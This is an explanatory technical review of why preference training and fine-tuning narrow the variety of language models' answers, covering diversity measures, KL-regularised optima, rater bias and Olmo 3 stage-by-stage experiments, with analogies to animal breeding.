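# Preserving behavioural diversity in language models under preference training, and what breeding programmes can teach about it

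## How language models are trained on preferences, and how the variety of their answers is measured

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Software generates writing by drawing one piece at random according to these probabilities, appending it and repeating. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can produce a different answer each time, and the model's output diversity is how much those answers differ. Behavioural diversity is broader and covers variation in models' ideas, strategies, stances and errors, within one model or across several.

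Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant by training it towards answers that people prefer. The resulting assistants are more useful but tend to give fewer distinct answers than the original models. Similarly, a breeder who selects strongly for milk yield gets more milk but a narrower gene pool. Breeders and conservation biologists have developed ways to measure, slow and sometimes reverse that narrowing. Whether those methods can help with language models depends on what the models lose and at which step of training they lose it.

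### From base model to assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers adjust the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts a very large text collection well. For Olmo 3, an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI, the collection contained up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe two shorter rounds that followed, one weighted towards mathematics, code and general knowledge and one on long documents. The result is a base model, which only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer, another question or an insult. Producing the base model took about 47 of the 56 days needed to train the larger Olmo 3 model, and turning it into an assistant took the other nine.

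Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the work behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, people wrote the examples. Now other models often write them. Olmo 3's reasoning version imitated about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two teacher models, by the count of Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

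The next stage is preference training, whose classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model and optimising the language model against it. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. The reward model is a second network that gives each answer a single number, and developers fit it so that the gap between two numbers predicts people's choices. The usual Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a person picks answer A over answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives A a 73% chance. The method assumes a single person whose wishes fit one reward function, but actual feedback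 comes from many people, who are not a representative sample of humanity. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI reported a labelling workforce about half Filipino and Bangladeshi, and about half aged 25 to 34.

Reinforcement learning then raises the probability of answers that score well. Because the reward model is an approximation, the language model can drift towards answers that it scores too highly, so developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward. For each answer, the penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new model's probability of giving that answer and a reference model's probability of giving it. The reference is usually the model after SFT. The penalty is 2.3β for an answer that has become ten times as likely, and zero for one whose probability has not changed. A large β therefore keeps the model close to where it started. InstructGPT's developers used the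 penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), it also keeps answers varied and prevents collapse onto a single high-reward answer.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which does without the separate reward model. They showed that a language model's own probabilities already imply a reward for each answer. Up to a constant for each prompt, this reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's new and reference probabilities. Developers can put the implied reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and train on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the biggest steps on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. The formula still includes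 the KL penalty, through β.

Many current models then go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, describes as fine-tuning for domains where developers can construct prompts with checkable answers. A checker compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs its code against tests, without using human preferences. In Olmo 3 this stage has no KL penalty. The Olmo 3 family also includes "RL-Zero" models, which are trained on checkable rewards directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO, so researchers can separate the effects of the stages.

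Sampling temperature, which is applied after training, also affects variety. It sharpens or flattens the probabilities before each word is drawn. If two possible next words have probabilities of 75% and 25% at temperature 1, they have probabilities of 90% and 10% at 0.5, and 63% and 37% at 2. Raising the temperature makes unlikely continuations more probable in general, including nonsense, so it is a poor way to recover one particular idea that training has made rare. Because temperature affects variety, diversity figures from different studies are comparable only at matched settings. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6, while many other researchers use 1.0.

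### Three losses with similar names

Mode collapse is the concentration of one model's answers on a few favoured ones. The term comes from image generators of the 2010s, which sometimes learned to produce the same handful of pictures over and over. By 2023 researchers were using it for language models too. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, say that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) analyses 4,374 stories and reports that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo wrote more generic and repetitive fiction than the company's earlier aligned models.

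Variety within one model's answers is separate from differences between models. If ten models each repeated a single, different answer, a user who consulted all ten would still find ten answers. Each model could also give varied answers but have the same spread as the other nine. The two quantities can move in opposite directions. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared model releases from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures of text. Differences among one model's own answers shrank on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while differences between models grew on 14 of 21.

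Model collapse happens over generations, as developers train each new model on the previous model's output. Rare content disappears first, and quality can then decline. According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), Shumailov and colleagues gave the first formal account of it. *Position* (2025), a review of 28 publications on the subject, found at least eight definitions of model collapse, one of which is also called "mode collapse". The definition most relevant to variety, listed in *Context Collapse* (2026), is the disappearance of "tail" data, the rare cases at the edge of a distribution.

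The causes also differ. Preference training removes answers through selection, because raters or a reward model scored them lower, and a rare answer can become common if it scores well. A finite sample of model output loses rare content through what geneticists call drift, because the sample contains few or no copies of it, regardless of merit. Real pipelines combine the two. Olmo 3's SFT data is a finite sample of output from two teacher models, and preference training with DPO comes right after it.

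The value of diverse answers depends on the task. Users who sample a model many times and keep the best answer, or take a majority vote, gain little if all the samples agree. On a set of school mathematics problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that a vote over 16 answers improved the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy by 24%, but the fully trained reasoning model's by only 0.4%. In creative work, variety is valuable in itself, and on contested questions a single stance from a widely used assistant can crowd out others that reasonable people hold. But some variety is worth losing. Rafailov and colleagues point out that developers may want a model to be aware of a misconception that half the population believes, but do not want it to assert that misconception in half of its answers. Nor do developers want harmful instructions or broken code. On one programming test, less than a tenth of the diversity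 that Olmo 3 lost was among correct programs, and the rest came from errors. On a test of following precise instructions, however, 83% of the lost diversity was among correct answers.

### Measures of variety

Findings about diversity often seem to conflict because researchers measure different things. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) compares several of these findings. Guo and colleagues found that instruction tuning tends to make vocabulary more varied and meaning less varied. Shypula and colleagues found that preference training made wording less varied but meaning more varied, when they counted only valid outputs.

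The simplest measures of variety compare only the wording of answers. They count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) defines distinct-n as the number of different n-grams in ten answers to one prompt, divided by the total number of n-grams in those answers. Ten identical answers score 0.1 if no n-gram repeats within the answer. Because long texts inevitably reuse phrases, an adjusted version divides instead by the number of different n-grams that an equal number of random draws from the vocabulary would give.

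Researchers compare the meanings of answers using embeddings. A second network converts each answer into a list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. Mean embedding distance is the average distance between these lists over all pairs of answers, usually calculated as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It can move in the opposite direction to word-based scores. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the Olmo 3 reasoning model told more similar stories than the base model, but in more varied words. Mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 in the base model to 0.20 in the reasoning model, while the adjusted n-gram score rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

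Embedding distance is a popular measure of diversity, but it has weaknesses. When Qiu and colleagues asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of answers, embedding similarity correlated only moderately with judgements of shared meaning (0.42, against 0.61 for a method that matches answers sentence by sentence). In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures on collections whose diversity they controlled. They separated variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly items fall into them) and disparity (how far apart the categories lie). No measure responded to just one of these. Mean distance did well on simulated data but about half as well on Wikipedia sentences, and they advise against using it, though its performance depended considerably on the embedding network.

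Another approach sorts the answers into types and measures how common each type is. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) labels stories that begin "Once upon a time" by their meaning and computes the entropy of the labels. Entropy is the sum of −p log p over the types, where p is each type's share. It is zero when every answer is of one type and highest when all types are equally common. Most people find its units hard to interpret, so ecologists raise e to the power of the entropy. This gives the effective number, which is how many equally common types would have the same diversity.

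Suppose a model answers one prompt 16 times, with one idea in 12 of the answers and another idea in 4. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, the entropy is 0.56, and the effective number of ideas is e^0.56, or 1.75. An even split would give 2. This measure is one of the Hill numbers, which ecologists use and which differ in how much weight they give to rare types. Another Hill number is the plain count of types, which is 2 here. A third gives more weight to common types and comes to 1.6. It is calculated from the chance that two random draws are of different types, which geneticists call heterozygosity. If all 16 answers were differently worded paraphrases of one idea, the effective number would be 1.

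That calculation needs someone to decide which answers share an idea. The Vendi Score (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) needs only a similarity between 0 and 1 for each pair of answers. It puts the similarities in a table, divides them by the number of answers, and calculates the effective number from the table's eigenvalues, which sum to one and replace the shares in the formula. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends this to the other Hill numbers. The score reflects added ideas more clearly than mean distance does. If any two answers either match completely or not at all, going from four equally common ideas to eight doubles the Vendi Score but raises the mean distance only from 0.75 to 0.875.

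But similarities between real texts are seldom 0 or 1. The table below uses assumed similarities of 0.9 between two phrasings of one idea and 0.7 between different ideas. The second value is well above 0 because answers to the same prompt share a topic.

| Sixteen answers to one prompt | Effective number of ideas | Mean distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 paraphrases of one idea | 1 | 0.10 | 1.76 |
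| 12 of one idea, 4 of another | 1.75 | 0.18 | 2.22 |
| 16 different ideas | 16 | 0.30 | 3.88 |

The Vendi Score ranks these sets of answers in the right order but greatly compresses the differences between them. Sixteen paraphrases of one idea score 1.76, almost exactly the score that counting by ideas gives when sixteen answers are split 12–4 between two ideas. Sixteen different ideas score less than four. Karouzos and colleagues report that the Vendi Score of Olmo 3's answers fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. This suggests that the answers became less varied, but it does not mean that the number of ideas fell from 3.4 to 1.8.

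Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right, measures variety only indirectly. A model with a 20% chance of solving each problem on each independent try will solve about 97% of the problems within 16 tries. A model that always solves the same fifth of the problems and never solves the rest also scores 20% on one try, but it still scores 20% after 16. A gap between pass@1 and pass@16 therefore suggests useful variation, but it doesn't show whether the correct answers differ from each other. On a set of programming problems, Olmo 3's reasoning model scored 87.7% with one try and 95.7% with sixteen, while the Olmo 3 model that answers directly scored 81.2% and 98.2%.

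### Wording against approach: a test in mathematics

Mathematics offers a fairly clean test of what diversity measures detect, because two correct solutions can reach the same answer by different methods. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) classed two solutions as different in approach if they used different mathematical tools (such as algebra or geometry), set the problem up differently, or took different viewpoints. They treated differences in wording, notation or layout as superficial. Seventeen annotators labelled 80 pairs of correct solutions, with two annotators per pair, and agreed on 80% of the pairs. Agreement was 91% in algebra but only 67% in both geometry and counting problems, so the distinction between approach and surface is not always clear.

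To work at scale, they had the language model GPT-5.2 group solutions by approach. It matched the human labels on 85% of the pairs, and on all but 2 of the 64 pairs where the annotators had agreed. They then selected 469 problems with at least three workable approaches and tested whether five existing measures, given two sets of four solutions, would score the set with more approaches higher. The measures did well when one set had a single approach and the other had two, but their success rate dropped substantially when the comparison was two against three, or three against four. A separate test showed that this was because light rewording moved two solutions with the same approach further apart, on word overlap and on embedding distance, than two solutions with different approaches.

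The error carries over into training. Lee and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on mathematics problems with checkable answers, using GRPO, a standard algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Accuracy on olympiad problems rose from 15.2% to 27.8%, but the expected number of different approaches among 16 correct solutions fell from 2.302 to 1.786. Only correct solutions count towards that figure, so the loss of wrong answers cannot explain the fall. They also tried three methods that reward diversity during training. The number of approaches ended at 1.853 when diversity was measured by embeddings, 1.519 by word overlap and 1.884 by distinct equations. Over three repeat runs, all three methods stayed well below the base model and within the range of plain GRPO. The word-overlap method did raise the diversity score it rewarded in the later part of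 training, but 80.6% of the gain came from greater differences between solutions that used the same approach.

Variety of approach was also the kind that helped solve more problems. When GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 solutions per problem, at least one was correct for 83.9% of problems if all 16 followed one approach, and for 89.2% if they covered four. The gain shrank to about two points when the model had to come up with the approaches itself.

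The experiments used small models, problems chosen for having several solutions, and training on checkable answers instead of human preferences, so the figures do not carry over to chat assistants. The case against surface measures is stronger, since the main results held when Claude Sonnet 5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge. Rewarding the model for approaches that a judge counted as different failed. With a Qwen model as the judge during training, GPT-5.2 counted between 1.43 and 1.50 approaches afterwards, fewer than after GRPO with no diversity reward. In one run, GPT-5.2's count fell by 38%, while the count from the judge that had supplied the reward fell by only 18%.

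## Theory: why optimising for preferences concentrates the answers

The small model that Lee and colleagues trained on mathematics stopped using some approaches, even though every correct solution earned the same reward. Preference training adds further pressure against variety because some acceptable answers score higher than others. We can examine how each kind of reward affects variety by working out which distribution of answers would be best under the developers' objective, and then asking whether training reaches it.

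### The best distribution under a KL penalty

Let R(y) be the reward for answer y, and π_ref(y) the probability that the reference model gives it. Developers look for the new distribution π with the highest value of

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence in the second term is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from the new model. One distribution does better than all others:

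π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

The formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The constant Z makes the resulting probabilities add up to one.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the full proof. Rearranging the formula gives R(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the reference probabilities and leaves β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π_opt). Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π_opt.

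Physicists know this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, with β as the temperature. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), control theorists arrived at the same form in the 2000s, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, work out what the formula means for variety. They compare two answers at a time, so that Z cancels:

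π_opt(A)/π_opt(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((R(A) − R(B))/β)

Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally likely at the start and A scores 0.1 higher. When β is 0.1, A becomes e, or about 2.72, times as likely as B, so their probabilities are about 73% and 27%. When β is 0.01, the ratio is e^10, or about 22,000, and A's probability is above 99.99%. At 0.001, a value GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the ratio is more than 10^43. In simple cases, selection in a breeding population also multiplies the odds between two types by a constant each generation, so lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 has the same effect on the odds as ten generations of selection instead of one.

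Now suppose that the two answers earn equal rewards but start at 90% and 10%. The exponential is 1, so their ratio stays at 90 to 10 whatever β is. Training makes wrong answers disappear, but even with a weaker penalty, it doesn't make the rarer correct answer more common relative to the other.

If the rarer answer is also better, by 0.1, the reward favours it while the starting odds favour the common answer. The two are equally likely when β is 0.1/log 9, or about 0.046. The common answer is more likely above that value, but as β falls below it, the rarer answer soon makes up nearly all the output. Variety between the two is therefore greatest at an intermediate β. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a simulation with 100 possible answers. From the rewards and starting probabilities of two good answers, they calculated that the favourite should switch at a β of about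 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

### Whether the direction of the penalty matters

*Beyond Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of variety to the "mode-seeking" behaviour of the standard "reverse" KL penalty, and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) presents other divergences as a neglected way to reduce that loss. The reverse penalty averages over the new model's answers, and it is high when the new model gives answers that were unlikely under the reference model. KL divergence is not symmetric, so the "forward" penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), instead averages over the reference model's answers and is high when the new model has dropped some of them.

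The idea that minimising the reverse divergence favours one mode comes from fitting simple curves to complicated data. If someone fits a single bell curve to a distribution with two humps, minimising the reverse divergence places the curve on one hump, while minimising the forward divergence spreads it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues object that a language model is flexible enough to fit both humps, so either divergence can bring it close to the target, and the target's shape matters more than the choice of divergence.

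For the forward penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues derive a different target, β × π_ref(y)/(Λ − R(y)), where Λ is the one number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. Two equally rewarded answers keep their starting probability ratio under this formula too. They also prove that training with a forward penalty does not, in general, follow the gradient of a forward divergence towards any fixed target, so intuitions about forward divergence do not automatically apply.

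But the direction matters when rewards are unequal. For two answers whose scores differ by 0.1, the table gives the higher-scoring answer's final share under each formula.

| β | Starts at 50%, reverse penalty | Starts at 50%, forward penalty | Starts at 10%, reverse penalty | Starts at 10%, forward penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 70.7% | 23.2% | 31.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 95.2% | 99.96% | 91.1% |
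| 0.001 | almost 100% | 99.5% | almost 100% | 99.1% |

If both answers start out equally likely and β is 0.01, the lower-scoring one keeps nearly 5% under a forward penalty, about a thousand times its share under a reverse one. Under the forward penalty, that share falls roughly in proportion to β, not exponentially. So GX-Chen and colleagues are right that neither direction guarantees variety, but at the same small β the forward penalty leaves second-best answers a much larger share. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that developers could get the forward optimum from a reverse penalty if they first put the rewards through a particular increasing function, so changing the direction is equivalent to rescaling the rewards.

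### From a small majority to near-unanimity

In preference training, the rewards come from people's choices. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, follow those choices through to the final distribution. If a share p of raters prefers answer A to answer B, a reward model that fits the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly puts A ahead by log(p/(1 − p)). With that gap in the ratio formula, the logarithm and the exponential cancel. From an even start, the odds of A against B become

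(p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

A 60 to 40 split among raters means odds of 1.5. When β is 0.1, the optimum raises those odds to the tenth power, which gives 58 to 1, or about 98 to 2. An 80 to 20 split becomes about a million to one. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the exponent lies between 10 and 100. The model's answers would match the raters' split only if β were 1. The same holds for DPO, which has the same optimum as RLHF.

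The earlier example of two answers 0.1 apart in reward corresponds to a preference of just 52.5% to 47.5%. Slocum and colleagues argue that even a choice between synonyms, on which people have no strong preference, would end with the model using one word nearly all the time. But by their formula, both words would survive an exact tie. A 51 to 49 preference becomes 60 to 40 when β is 0.1 and 98 to 2 when β is 0.01, so the synonym argument requires both a slight preference and a weak penalty. Slight preferences are probably common, because a reward model will rarely give two different answers exactly the same score, and its errors affect the outcome as much as real preferences do.

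Whether this amplification is a fault depends on why the raters disagree. If 80% of them pick the correct answer and 20% misread the question, developers want the model to side with the majority nearly every time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this. In the preference dataset they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and other researchers think much of this is random error. If so, amplifying the majority cancels out individual mistakes, as a vote would.

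Their opposite case is an imagined survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people favour a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. An assistant that recommended a higher minimum wage 99% of the time would hide a real disagreement. The formula treats both cases alike because it depends only on the share p.

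### A preference for familiar text

Slocum and colleagues' result amplifies whatever raters happen to prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters' preferences also lean consistently towards typical text. They cite psychological findings that people come to like what they have met before, and that they judge easily processed text to be truer and better. To represent this bias, they write the reward as the answer's true usefulness plus α × log π_ref(y), where α measures how strongly raters favour text that is probable under the base model. (A noise term that depends only on the prompt makes no difference to the optimum.) The optimum then becomes proportional to

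π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness/β)

Any α above zero therefore raises the reference distribution to a power above one. Among equally useful answers, this acts like a lower sampling temperature, except that it applies to whole answers rather than to one word at a time. If α equals β, the power is 2, and a 90% to 10% split between two equally useful answers becomes odds of 81 to 1, or about 99% to 1%. Without the typicality bias, which favours the answer that was already more common, the split would have stayed at 90% to 10%.

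Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and measured how strongly the helpfulness ratings tracked each answer's log-probability per token under a base model. α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with that of GLM 4.5.

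Both values are far from zero, so raters in this dataset seem to favour probable text. However, part of the effect may not be bias, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and a clearer answer may be both more probable and more helpful.

The size of the effect is also hard to infer from the estimate, because Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token, while their formula uses the total log-probability of the answer. Putting 0.57 directly into the formula with a β of 0.1 gives a power of 6.7, which would turn a 90 to 10 split between two answers into more than a million to one. But if both answers are 100 tokens long, 0.57 per unit of average log-probability is only 0.0057 per unit of total log-probability. The power is then about 1.06, and 90 to 10 becomes 91 to 9. With a β of 0.01, the power is 1.57 and the split becomes 97 to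 3. The data therefore support the existence of a typicality bias much better than they support any particular amount of collapse.

### Expected return without a penalty

The formulas so far assume a KL penalty, but some developers, including Olmo 3's, now leave it out of reinforcement learning. The RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* notes that the optimum derived above does not apply to such training. Without a penalty, a model does best by giving only answers with the highest reward. If several answers tie, every mixture of them is equally good, and the mixture the model ends up with depends on the course of training.

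Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) argue in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that the course of training itself leads to collapse. Expected return is the average reward across outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They study the simplest possible learner, which has one adjustable score per outcome and turns the scores into probabilities. Under gradient ascent on expected return, an outcome's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. The rate depends on probability because the learner tries likely outcomes more often and so reinforces them more often.

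Suppose a model gives one correct answer a probability of 45% and another 5%, and wrong answers make up the other 50%. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.5, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. But the common answer's score rises at a rate of 0.225 and the rare one's at 0.025. If all the wrong answers share a single score, Sinha and colleagues' equations imply that the ratio between the correct answers grows from 9 to 1 to about 80 to 1 by the time the probability of a wrong answer falls to 1%. The optimum with a KL penalty would keep the ratio at 9 to 1.

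They illustrate the effect with a small grid in which a learner could reach one goal by 35 paths and another, equally rewarded, by only 7. Under standard training with a bonus for randomness, the learner ended up going to the first goal almost every time. It had found both goals early on, so failure to explore cannot explain the result. An idea that a model can express in many ways might have a similar advantage over one it can express in only a few.

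However, Sinha and colleagues claim too much when they describe collapse as exponential and unavoidable. In the example above, both advantages shrink towards zero as the wrong answers disappear, so the gap between the correct answers widens more and more slowly. If every possible outcome earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and nothing would change.

They also write that their equation holds with or without a KL penalty, but their proof contains no such term. A penalty pulls the model back towards the reference ratios, and this pull balances the pressure towards collapse at π_opt, where a reference ratio of 90 to 10 stays at 90 to 10. Elsewhere they describe the penalty more reasonably, as something that opposes collapse and needs careful tuning. Their argument is strongest for training without a penalty, or with one too weak to correct the imbalance before training stops.

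### Possible answers and likely answers

One reply to such arguments is that the KL penalty prevents collapse, a common view that Rafailov and colleagues share. *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* defends this view by comparing the reference distribution to a prior belief and the reward to evidence that updates it. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, also add a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness to their training objective, partly to avoid mode collapse.

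The formula partly supports this view, because an exponential is never zero. The optimum therefore gives some probability to every answer that the reference model could give, but that probability may be far too small to matter. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem for which 60% of the preferred solutions use classical geometry and 40% use coordinates, although only coordinates will solve it. If β is 0.1 and the reference model uses both methods equally often, the optimum uses coordinates in 1.7% of its attempts. The chance of getting at least one such attempt in 16 is then 24%, compared with 99.97% if the model had kept to the 60–40 split. With a β of 0.01, it would take about 400 quadrillion attempts on average to get one.

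Another reply, in a comment on *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, is that models often should converge on a single answer because the best action is not random. The commenter suggests that developers who want ten different answers should reward difference directly instead of hoping that closeness to web text will produce it. This fits GX-Chen and colleagues' view that collapse is often the correct solution to the problem as developers have posed it. For that reason, GX-Chen, Slocum, Sinha and their respective colleagues all propose changes to the objective.

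### From the optimum to a trained model

Training can fail to reach the distribution that theory proves optimal. GX-Chen and colleagues asked a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded both equally. Because the rewards were equal, the optimum under a KL penalty keeps the two numbers in their original ratio. Yet when they repeated the training across a range of β values, all but one run ended with the model giving only one of the numbers.

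Most runs settled on 1, which was more likely before training, but not all did. The optimum cannot explain a run that settles on 2, because it never moves probability towards the less likely of two equally rewarded answers. A process that reinforces whichever answer happens to get ahead could explain it. A geneticist would attribute at least part of this loss to drift, since the reward favoured neither number and each training step used a finite batch of samples. Chance can therefore remove answers during reward-based training, as well as when developers train a model on another model's output.

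Training can miss the optimum for other reasons too. Developers stop after a limited number of steps, and changing the weights for one prompt also affects answers to others. The algorithm may also not apply the intended penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues note that GRPO, the algorithm in Lee and colleagues' mathematics experiment, may have estimated the forward divergence although its designers intended the reverse. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* derives how to weight each form of the penalty to get the intended gradient when the training samples come from an earlier version of the model.

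The theory also does not show how much each cause contributes to the loss of diversity in a real assistant. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL term for amplifying majorities, Zhang and colleagues blame raters' bias towards typical answers, and Sinha and colleagues blame the use of expected return as the objective. All three would make answers less varied, so we cannot identify the cause from a fall in diversity alone, but other observations could help. If amplified majorities are the main cause, the loss should grow with the size of raters' majorities and as β falls. If typicality bias is the main cause, the surviving answers should be the ones the base model already favoured, even among equally good answers. If expected return is the main cause, different answers should sometimes win in repeated training runs, and diversity should keep falling with longer training even when rewards are tied.

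All of these arguments also take the reference distribution as given. When the reference is the model after SFT, any variety lost during SFT is already missing from π_ref when preference training begins.

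## Controlled experiments: which training stage loses the variety

Researchers can measure how much variety each training stage removes by sampling the model before and after that stage. The result affects the choice of remedy, because if most of the loss happens during SFT, a better objective for preference training would come too late to prevent it.

### SFT against RLHF

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison using LLaMA 7B, a base model with 7 billion weights. For summarising Reddit posts, they trained an SFT model on about 120,000 posts with reference summaries, fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons, and ran RLHF with a β of 0.05. For instruction following, they used models that other researchers had trained in a very similar way.

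They also tried best-of-N sampling, which draws 16 answers from the SFT model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This applies the reward model without changing any weights, so it helps separate the effect of the reward from that of reinforcement learning. It also selects much less strongly. Best-of-16 can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as it was, whereas the formula for the RLHF optimum turns a 60 to 40 preference into odds of about 3,300 to 1 when β is 0.05.

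To measure diversity, Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They compared the answers' wording using n-grams, their meaning using embedding distance, and their logic using a network that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. RLHF gave substantially less varied answers to the same prompt than SFT did. On some measures, even its answers to different prompts were more alike. But GPT-4 rated RLHF's answers higher, both on familiar kinds of prompt and on new ones, such as news articles for a model trained to summarise Reddit posts.

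Kirk and colleagues found the loss in summarisation but found no meaningful difference in diversity for instruction following, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Later researchers disagreed about which stage causes the loss. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the variety of next-word predictions and the variety of whole answers differently. Karouzos and colleagues cite it for the claim that the reward stage causes losses in creative tasks, alongside other work that attributes losses in storytelling to DPO and losses in reasoning to SFT.

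### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues suspected that the training data mattered as much as the method. They followed 13 checkpoints (saved versions) of the 7B Olmo 3 model over 15 tasks, including summarisation, programming, mathematics, stories and contested questions. The checkpoints form three lineages:

- Think, the reasoning model, goes through SFT on worked solutions from two teacher models, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable rewards.
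- Instruct, which answers directly, goes through the same three stages with different SFT and DPO data. Its SFT examples come from more sources and leave out the reasoning.
- RL-Zero consists of six models that had reinforcement learning straight from the base model.

The table shows the mean embedding distance between answers after each training stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

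| Lineage | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

SFT therefore removed 62% of the base model's diversity in Think and 38% in Instruct, while DPO removed 4% and 23%. DPO removed less in Think partly because there was less left to remove, but it also removed a smaller share of what remained, about a tenth compared with more than a third in Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model's answers are already alike, the preferred and rejected answers in a DPO pair are both close to what the model would write anyway, so training on them changes little.

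The two lineages ended with nearly the same variety. The Vendi Score, only a rough guide to the number of ideas, fell from about 3.4 effective modes to about 1.8 on average, and from 6.9 to 2.6 on stories. Some of the steepest falls in Think were on contested questions (78%) and on questions that invite common misconceptions (79%). Think's answers to the contested questions still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected a real range of stances or just inconsistency.

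Sampling temperature does not explain the losses. Sampling the base model at 0.6, instead of the 1.0 that the Olmo 3 developers recommend, reduced its embedding distance by 11% on average, which is small compared with a loss of 62%.

### What SFT did in the Instruct lineage

Instruct's 38% loss is measured against the base model, but its SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's own SFT therefore raised diversity from 38% of the base level to 62%, the largest recovery in this family, where SFT also caused the largest loss.

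Karouzos and colleagues credit the broader data for the recovery, since the roughly 2.2 million new examples included answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. They acknowledge that retraining a collapsed model may itself have contributed. The DPO data also differed between the lineages. Instruct's had more pairs, added multi-turn conversations, and included preferences judged by a GPT model. The comparison therefore shows that the same sequence of methods can lose variety at different stages, but it cannot separate the effects of the SFT data, the DPO data and the starting checkpoint.

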